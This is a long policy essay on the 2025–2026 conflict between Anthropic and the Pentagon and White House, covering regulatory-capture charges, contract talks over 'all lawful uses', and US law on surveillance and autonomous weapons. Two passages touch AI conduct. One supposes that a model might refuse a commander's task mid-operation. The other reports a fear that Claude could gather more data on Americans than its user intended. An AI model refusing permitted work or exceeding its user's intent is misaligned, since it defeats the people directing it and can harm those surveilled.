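On 13 October Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature" that people must understand before they can tame it. Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He later accused the company of trying to "backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states such as California.

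Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. Sacks meant a related tactic, in which a large company asks for rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. If a law made every AI developer hire twenty people to check its models and fill in reports, a company with billions of dollars in revenue would hardly notice the expense, but a startup with thirty employees might have to close. Frightening the public makes such a law easier to pass. Gizmodo, which was critical of Sacks, agreed that this is a real problem in AI and noted that a few years earlier, technology companies had successfully lobbied state legislatures for privacy laws they liked.

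Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, added that safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". He was right that a California law would have national effects, because most leading American AI companies have their headquarters in the state. Amodei gave that as a reason for supporting a law there. But it is more doubtful that anyone was sneaking the law in, because the legislature debated the bill in public and Anthropic openly endorsed it.

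Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave a longer answer a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He agreed with Vance that the country should maximize AI's benefits and minimize its harms. He listed Anthropic's government contracts, its praise for the Action Plan and its hiring from both parties. He also said that the company had tens of thousands of startups as customers and no reason to hurt them. In response to the charge of "woke AI", he cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that had found an older version of Claude less politically biased than most of its main competitors. He conceded that no company's model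 is perfectly balanced.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with only "a single proposed amendment" to the budget bill. This was true of the bill but understated the dispute. In the same statement, he argued that selling American chips to China was a greater danger than any state law.

The main bill that Anthropic backed in 2025 was California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the law applies to Anthropic but not to the startups that Sacks said he was defending. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, which counts against the claim that it wanted to use regulation to crush small rivals.

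A more modest version of the charge is easier to defend. Anthropic was already publishing a safety protocol, so SB 53 required little change from it, and the law would oblige its large competitors to publish one too. But OpenAI, Google and Meta had published similar documents by then, so Anthropic gained a small advantage at most. Its earlier record doesn't fit the charge well either. In 2023 Clark had spoken against licensing AI developers, and in 2024 the company had asked for a weaker SB 1047. In June 2025 Clark also criticized a New York safety bill, saying that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it didn't cover those companies.

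Sacks had a stronger case about the ban on state laws. Anthropic helped defeat the ban, which kept alive hundreds of state bills that it had not written, some of which could be expensive for a startup without lawyers. Amodei said he preferred a single national standard and objected to the ban because Congress was offering no standard to replace the state laws. That position is reasonable, but it may not help a startup facing several sets of rules. Sacks's phrase "principally responsible" is still too strong. States had been passing AI laws in large numbers before this fight, and Anthropic was on the opposite side from OpenAI and Google, both much larger companies.

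Export controls on chips served both Anthropic's stated principles and its interests, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic had also given up revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. In December, Chhabra, by then its head of national security, testified to a Senate subcommittee about *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

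Sacks had interests of his own. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether he was being hypocritical, since he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley firms. It asked the same of Anthropic, which was raising billions of dollars to build the technology it called frightening. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* said the charge of regulatory capture was hard to accept from Sacks and Elon Musk, who had gained influence over AI policy by working directly for the president. These interests are a reason to check Sacks's claims, but they don't make them false.

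On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that tried to achieve part of what the Senate had refused him. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the plan depended on winning in court or persuading Congress to act. Trump singled out only one state law in the order, Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, and did not mention SB 53.

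### What the government bought

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, under Biden. That November, two days after Trump won the election, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced a partnership to supply the model to these agencies. Claude Gov followed in March 2025, and Anthropic announced it in June.

In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, approved Claude at the highest security levels for unclassified work. These were the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5 and the "High" level of FedRAMP, the security review a commercial cloud service must pass before agencies can use it for sensitive work. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency also gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects.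 It did so before the ban of February 2026, so the vetting must have started by August 2024, when Biden was still president.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed the two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million. Amodei described the work as building prototypes. Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI got agreements of the same size, so the Pentagon was trying out several suppliers.

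The widest and cheapest deal came on 12 August, when GSA (2025) announced that any executive branch agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1, with technical help from Anthropic. Congress and the courts could have it on the same terms if they approved it themselves. Anthropic was giving the product away in the hope of winning customers, as OpenAI had done a week earlier. The deal came three weeks after Trump's order on "woke AI", but the White House did not publish instructions for applying that order until December, so the deal is weak evidence about whether officials considered Claude neutral.

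Civilian agencies used Claude. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made it available to its workforce of nearly 10,000, and the Office of Personnel Management listed it as a pilot project, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In January 2026, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced that it had used Claude to help plan a Mars rover's drive.

### How united the government was

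The purchases were administration policy. GSA presented the August deal as a direct contribution to Trump's AI Action Plan, and its acting administrator called it proof that the United States was setting the standard for governments. In October, Sacks himself pointed to the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sacks did so while denying that his criticism had led federal officials to scrutinize Anthropic, and that he said the company had chosen to portray itself as the administration's enemy.

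The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and Anthropic helped with that, but it got in the way of the administration's effort to stop states from regulating AI. Officials' concerns about the company also depended on their jobs. Security staff had to decide whether they could trust it with secrets, while Sacks cared about what it was telling Congress and state legislatures. Someone could consistently approve of Claude and resent Anthropic's lobbying. During the May podcast, one of Sacks's co-hosts praised Claude as a great product.

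The purchases complicate the government's later case but do not settle it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the two restrictions were already in force when the Pentagon granted the clearance, and that the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026. If the restrictions did endanger national security, the Pentagon's own reviewers had failed to notice. But granting a clearance does not commit the Pentagon to a supplier's terms forever, and buyers often discover what a contract prevents only after they start using the product. The September quarrel suggests that some officials had discovered what the restrictions prevented months before the Pentagon talks collapsed.

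On 4 December, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties in Washington to try to repair the relationship. They discussed AI policy, export controls and how democracies could win the AI race, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025). In the court record, his emails with Emil Michael about what the Pentagon could do with Claude begin on the same day.

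## The contract negotiations, late 2025 to February 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeals case, the Pentagon had never insisted on this before. Officials had been using Claude Gov for about six months under a usage policy that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and Anthropic says it knew of no objection.

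By then Anthropic and the Pentagon were working closely together. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In the July 2025 agreements, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each promised to build prototypes for purposes ranging from combat to logistics, and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The Pentagon could accept restrictions on a prototype fairly easily, but it had more reason to object to them on a platform meant for the whole department.

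Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not those two bans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to give up in its account of the talks.

Both sides had some leverage. Hegseth announced GenAI.mil in December with Google's Gemini as its first model, according to the Wikipedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*. By 24 February, Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying the new network, Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press. But the Pentagon still depended on Claude for its classified systems. Claude was reportedly the only model of its class there, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

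### The 4 December meeting

The two sides met on 4 December 2025 and later gave conflicting accounts of what Anthropic had offered. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its restrictions. In his March memorandum, he had described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

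Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* describes what may be the same conversation. Officials asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help during a missile attack because of its ban on autonomous weapons. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defense. A spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said that every draft Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defense.

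Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also denied in a sworn declaration that she or any other employee had said the company wanted an approval role, according to AIChief. Her denial and Michael's declaration could both be true if someone at Anthropic offered to consider exceptions case by case, meaning to be flexible, and Michael understood this to mean that a commander would need the company's permission. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

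Michael's worry made sense even if he misdescribed the offer. A missile fired from another continent can arrive in about half an hour, which leaves little time to call a supplier. A contract exception for missile defense would solve that problem, but it would not cover an emergency that nobody had thought of when drafting it. But a commander who went ahead without calling would have risked only a breach of contract, unless the model itself refused the task.

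### Hegseth's order and the January emails

Amodei's illness in December helped delay the talks for several weeks, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). On 9 January, before the talks resumed, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. Under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

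The order covered every supplier, so at this stage the Pentagon was asking Anthropic only for what it also wanted from Google and OpenAI. The order also left Michael little room to bargain, because he could not accept the two restrictions as Anthropic had written them unless Hegseth made an exception to his own order.

On 14 January Michael wrote to Amodei that he hoped to hear a "revised POV". Amodei replied the next day, explaining his proposed limits in detail. He said the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave, including how they fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. Anthropic feared, for example, that Claude could collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

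Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). He also wrote that the Pentagon did not distinguish between defensive and offensive weapons. This was a problem for Anthropic's compromise on missile defense, which relied on that distinction.

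Amodei and Michael were partly arguing about different things. Amodei was explaining what Claude could not yet do safely, while Michael wanted to settle who would make that judgment. Even if Michael had agreed that Claude was too unreliable to control a weapon, he could have rejected the restriction, because the Pentagon tests models itself and a ban might remain in force after Claude became reliable enough. Amodei could have objected to "all lawful uses" while accepting the Pentagon's authority over military operations, because a legal use can be unsafe. He also pointed out that American law allows some domestic surveillance, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out.

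Disclosures cited in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) show that Michael held stock in xAI, an Anthropic competitor that accepted the Pentagon's clause. His stake is a good reason to check his account against other evidence, but it does not explain the demand, which was Hegseth's policy for the whole industry.

By February the dispute had reached the press. Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a New York Times interview on 12 February, and anonymous sources were describing both sides' positions to reporters. In their emails, Michael and Amodei each complained about the "noise". On 15 February, after another meeting, Amodei wrote in an email that some of Anthropic's intent may have been lost in the exchanges over legal language (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026).

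### The Venezuela episode

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the leader of Venezuela. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform built with Palantir that combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture for troops. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI center, said that an image circulated showing Claude in use alongside Maven during the operation, and that Anthropic officials then asked Palantir about its use.

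Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) reported that the questions made the Pentagon concerned that Anthropic did not support its aims. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Michael later spoke of a "whoa moment" when defense leaders realized how indispensable Claude had become and what losing it would mean.

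The court record contains less than the press reports. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had spoken to a software vendor and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refers to this only as the "Operation Incident". The record does not establish whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task or about the legality or ethics of the operation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude, and the government does not dispute that he said this.

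The question may have been innocent, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and asking a contractor was one of the few ways to find out. But the Pentagon heard about the conversation while Anthropic was insisting on limits to military use, so officials there could reasonably wonder whether the company would object to the next operation. Michael weakened his own argument when he wrote in the March memorandum that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If they did, the restrictions had not hindered the operation that alarmed him.

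### The ultimatum of 24 February

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth and other officials at the Pentagon on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", said he would love to work with Anthropic and called its concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the model was insecure or compromised. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it.

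Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon or any other agency. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Axios quoted an official as saying the talks were still going on because "we need them and we need them now".

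Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act is best known for letting the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them ahead of other orders. A company that willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000, and the person responsible can go to prison for up to a year. The Act also lets the government lend money or buy goods to expand production, and collect information from industry. Trump used the Act to get ventilators made in 2020. Biden relied on it for the reporting rules in his executive order on AI.

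It is unclear whether the Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The government can use it to have its orders filled first, but the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not accept the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of its regular terms, since it says it has never offered any customer a model without one. The Pentagon could have answered that the terms were not regular, because Anthropic had already written a looser policy for the military.

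The answer might also depend on what the Pentagon ordered. Heck understood Hegseth to mean the same services without the contractual limits. Axios reported that Hegseth wanted to force Anthropic to tailor its model to the military's needs, which could involve new training. Forcing a company to sell a product it already makes is easier than forcing its engineers to build something they consider unsafe, and an order to build would probably have led to a long court fight.

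In a statement quoted by Live in the Future, Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The government could have replied that both threats addressed the same danger, a military depending on a supplier it does not trust. The military could escape that danger either by taking control of the supply or by getting rid of the supplier.

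The two threats are easier to explain as ways of pressing Anthropic to sign than as judgments about Claude. It would be strange for Hegseth to force the company to keep supplying the military if he believed it might sabotage military systems, and he had little reason to call Claude a danger if he wanted to keep it because it was so good.

### The wording in dispute

The Pentagon later told an interviewer that it had agreed in principle to both restrictions. Amodei disputed this in the same interview, transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that in the three days before the deadline, the Pentagon sent language that seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but contained qualifications such as "if the Pentagon deems it" appropriate.

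In a second disagreement, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", according to Circlo, which was relaying a Financial Times report. Government agencies can buy information about Americans from companies that collect it, such as phone companies. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explains that the main limit on this kind of surveillance used to be labor. No agency had enough people to read a month of everyone's text messages, but a model like Claude could read them.

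| Wording | Who wanted it | What it would have changed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for "all lawful uses" | The Pentagon, from September 2025 | Only the law and the Pentagon's own rules would have limited what it did with Claude. If Congress or the Pentagon loosened those rules, the limits on Claude would have loosened too, without a new contract. |
| Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, throughout | Very little, since both bans were already in force. Anthropic could have complained about a breach if it heard of one, but it could not have seen or blocked it. |
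| Restrictions with qualifications such as "if the Pentagon deems it" appropriate | The Pentagon, 24 to 27 February | Both subjects would have stayed in the contract, but the Pentagon would have decided when the limits applied. |
| No mention of "analysis of bulk acquired data" | The Pentagon, near the end of the talks | The Pentagon could have argued that using Claude to search data it had bought about Americans was not mass surveillance. |

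The first two rows come from the court record. The third comes from Amodei's description of a draft and the fourth from press reports, so the surrounding text could change what those phrases meant. For example, a qualification might have covered only emergencies, which would make it narrower than Amodei made it sound.

Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that OpenAI's contract, signed on the night of the ban, was a compromise that Anthropic had been offered and had rejected. He also said it gave the Pentagon the "all lawful use" it had wanted from Anthropic. If Lewin was right on both points, the Pentagon was willing to mention Anthropic's concerns in a contract but not to accept a ban on any lawful use. Officials saw putting a supplier's principles in writing as a real concession, but to Anthropic these terms meant giving up its restrictions.

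### The refusal and the last calls

On 26 February Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". In a public statement that day he said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept Hegseth's demand. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

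Amodei gave a different reason for each restriction. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lacked the judgment that professional troops show every day. He objected to surveillance because AI had become capable enough to combine location records, browsing history and social connections, each harmless by itself, into a detailed picture of any American's life. Better engineering might therefore resolve his first objection, but it would make the surveillance problem worse.

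In a post on X the same day, Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex", Fortune (2026) reported. Other officials believed Amodei was performing for Anthropic employees who were upset about Venezuela and for engineers at rival companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk*. They feared he would make it harder for the military to work with the whole industry, and thought he should have walked away more quietly. But Hegseth had also criticized AI companies' restrictions in public, and the Pentagon had set a three-day deadline.

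Amodei got unexpected support on the morning of the deadline from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman told CNBC that he mostly trusted Anthropic and that most of the field shared its limits, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). But he had told his staff the night before that he was negotiating his own agreement with the Pentagon, so he was not a neutral observer. Republican and Democratic lawmakers also expressed concern about the Pentagon's approach.

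Talks continued through Friday 27 February. According to one anonymous person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Hegseth's negotiator, Michael, was on the phone with Anthropic when Hegseth announced the designation online. Michael was suggesting that the company allow the analysis of some bulk data about Americans. He confirmed in a post that the talks had lasted until the announcement. If the account of the call is right, surveillance was the last obstacle that day.

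Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts after the ban. Many people at Anthropic and among Amodei's advisers thought the two sides had nearly reached a deal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). On 4 March, a day after the date on Hegseth's formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

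## What the law permits in surveillance and autonomous weapons

In February 2026, American law did not clearly prohibit either use that Anthropic refused to permit. The Supreme Court had never decided whether the government needs a warrant to analyze records it has bought about millions of people. The Pentagon's rules allowed fully autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them. A contract for "all lawful uses" would therefore have left both uses possible.

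### Warrants and company records

The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures". Police usually need a warrant to search a house or listen to a phone call, and a judge must first see good reason to expect that they will find evidence of a crime.

The protection is much weaker for records that a company holds. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank records because he had shared the information with his bank. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. This rule, known as the third-party doctrine, mattered less when companies had little information about their customers. A phone company's records now show where its customers sleep, which doctor they visit and whether they went to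 a protest.

The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The justices held, five to four, that the investigators had needed a warrant, because such records give a nearly complete account of a person's movements and nobody can live a normal life without creating them. But Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow. He left the older cases standing and said the court was not considering collection for foreign affairs or national security.

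*Carpenter* concerned records that investigators had forced a company to hand over. Government lawyers can argue that buying data is different, since the seller acts voluntarily and a private company could buy the same data. Privacy lawyers answer that the buyer learns just as much about the person as from compelled records. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that often criticizes government surveillance, told Hendrix that large-scale AI analysis of Americans' personal data conflicts with the Fourth Amendment. He conceded that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress had directly addressed the issue.

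The agency's own lawyers decide the question while it remains unsettled. People rarely find out that an agency has bought their records, so they can rarely challenge the purchase in court.

### Foreign intelligence and the Pentagon's rules

The military also obtains Americans' data while spying on foreigners. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), as it stood during the contract talks, the government could make American companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. A special court approved the general procedures every year. The government could not target Americans, but it collected their messages with foreign targets, and analysts could often search those messages for a particular American without a warrant. A proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House of Representatives in 2024 on a 212 to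 212 vote.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the surveillance that FISA does not cover, chiefly abroad. No court approves this collection in advance. Each agency handles information about Americans under procedures that the attorney general has approved.

The Pentagon's 2016 manual for its intelligence units limits how they collect information about Americans. Staff need an authorized purpose, must use the least intrusive means that will work, and may not collect information solely to monitor speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Compiling a list of the president's critics for its own sake would break those rules. However, the manual counts anything the public can buy as "publicly available" information, which is easier to collect under its rules. The Pentagon can also change the manual if the attorney general agrees.

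Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told Hendrix that a quarrel over domestic surveillance would make more sense with the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI than with the Pentagon. Toh pointed out that the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and that outsiders do not know how much data the agency shares with the Pentagon systems that use Claude.

### Data for sale

Many phone apps record their users' locations and pass them to advertising companies. Data brokers gather this data, combine it with other records and sell it. The records often list a device number instead of a name, but a phone that is at the same address every night is easy to link to a person. Toh said that brokers do not separate Americans from foreigners, so a model that searches a purchased dataset for foreign threats will also process data about Americans.

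The Pentagon has bought such data. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercial data. It also said that its staff needed special permission to search location data from phones in the United States, and had received it five times in two and a half years. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA said it bought some records of Americans' internet connections, though not the contents of their messages, and did not buy location data from phones it knew to be in the United States.

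These letters support both sides. Five searches in two and a half years is not mass surveillance, and the agencies restrained themselves without a supplier telling them to. But that restraint was their own policy, and in a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that commercial data now covers nearly everyone and includes facts the government could once have learned only by investigating a particular person.

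On 5 June, after the contract talks had failed, President Trump ordered national security agencies not to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum does not forbid anything that was previously legal, so an agency that thinks it may lawfully buy and analyze Americans' records can continue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. That is somewhat unfair, because Trump also made commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting privacy.

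### What it costs to read a million people's records

Amodei's argument about surveillance depends on how cheap analysis has become. Suppose an agency buys a year of records showing where one million people went, what they bought and which websites they visited. Suppose the records come to 750 words per person per day, and an analyst who reads 250 words a minute costs $50 an hour.

One person's records for a year would then contain about 274,000 words and take about 18 hours to read. Reading a million people's records would take 18.25 million hours, a year's work for about 9,100 full-time analysts, and would cost roughly $910 million. An agency would need a very good reason to do that and would find it hard to keep secret.

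AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word, so the same records contain 365 billion tokens. A model could read all of them for $365,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, or for about $1.8 million at $5 per million. The model would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the people, analysts would have to check 10,000 innocent people's records. Reading those in full would take about 90 analysts a year and cost about $9 million, still around a hundredth of the original price.

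These numbers leave out the price of data and secure computers. They also overstate the change in one respect, because agencies never needed to read everything. Ordinary software could already list every phone that had been near a certain building. A language model makes it affordable to answer vaguer questions, such as which of those people seem to be losing faith in the government. None of the laws described above sets a limit based on how cheaply an agency can analyze data it already holds.

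### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, first issued in 2012. The version in force during the negotiations was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific group of targets, that an operator has selected.

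The definitions depend on who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person chooses which targets to attack, even if its software finds, tracks and ranks possible targets and decides when to fire. Whether a weapon is autonomous may also depend on how troops use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, but an operator still has to approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

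| Type of weapon | What a person decides | Does it need the special senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, such as a homing missile fired at a chosen tank | Which target, or which specific group of targets, to attack | No |
| Supervised defense of a base, ship or vehicle, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles | When to switch it on and whether to stop it; the system chooses which objects to shoot | No, if it fires only at equipment |
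| Autonomous but non-lethal, such as a jammer that disables enemy electronics | When to switch it on | No, if it uses no physical force and affects only equipment |
| Autonomous attack, such as a drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Where and when to launch it | Yes, before development and again before use |

Some cases fall between these types. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example of a specific group of targets. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against such a formation, which scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the commander or the drones selected those targets.

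Every weapon the directive covers, whether or not it needs the review, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. Sending an anti-tank drone into a desert where only enemy tanks are moving might require one decision, at launch, while sending it into a town would require much more judgment. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot, although many people assume it does when they hear that a human will stay in control.

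### The senior review

Three officials must approve an autonomous attack weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it goes into use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, was the under secretary for research and engineering, so a new autonomous weapon would have needed his approval before development.

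The officials check that the weapon allows enough human judgment, that its makers have planned realistic tests, and that lawyers have reviewed it. They also check that it will stay within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions. A flow chart in the directive shows two possible outcomes: proceed, or do not develop or field the weapon. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons rather than banning them.

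The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in a March primer. Under a recent law, reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, so Congress may learn of it only after troops have used the weapon. The notice must include the reasons for the waiver, its expected length and a description of the weapon.

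Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had said little about how it applied the directive. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also no direct statement from the Pentagon that it had not.

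No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, but the law of war requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Toh doubted that these weapons could meet those requirements. If he was right, "all lawful uses" would already have excluded them, though the Pentagon's lawyers would have decided whether the weapons were lawful.

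### Pressure to rewrite the directive

Hegseth's January 2026 order on "any lawful use" implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In his June memorandum, Trump told Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision and argued that adding one made sense because AI was changing so quickly.

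The order did not specify whether to loosen or tighten the rules. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week later that a rushed revision could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or gave commanders less chance to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version under Biden, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). His trust is reasonable, because commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops. But that interest is less reassuring for civilians in another country, whose deaths have less serious consequences for a commander.

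The rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October on the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, wrote that the office had filled three of its ten positions for this work as of February, the month of the ultimatum to Anthropic. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The audit weakens the claim that the Pentagon's internal safeguards made a supplier's restrictions unnecessary, though it does not show that the senior weapons review was failing, because this office does not run that review.

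Meanwhile the Pentagon was preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The name does not prove that the Pentagon wants weapons that choose their own targets, since an unmanned drone may have a pilot on the ground who chooses every target. But commanders will have a strong reason to let the drones choose when thousands of cheap ones are in the air and an enemy is jamming their radio links.

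### How reliable the models are

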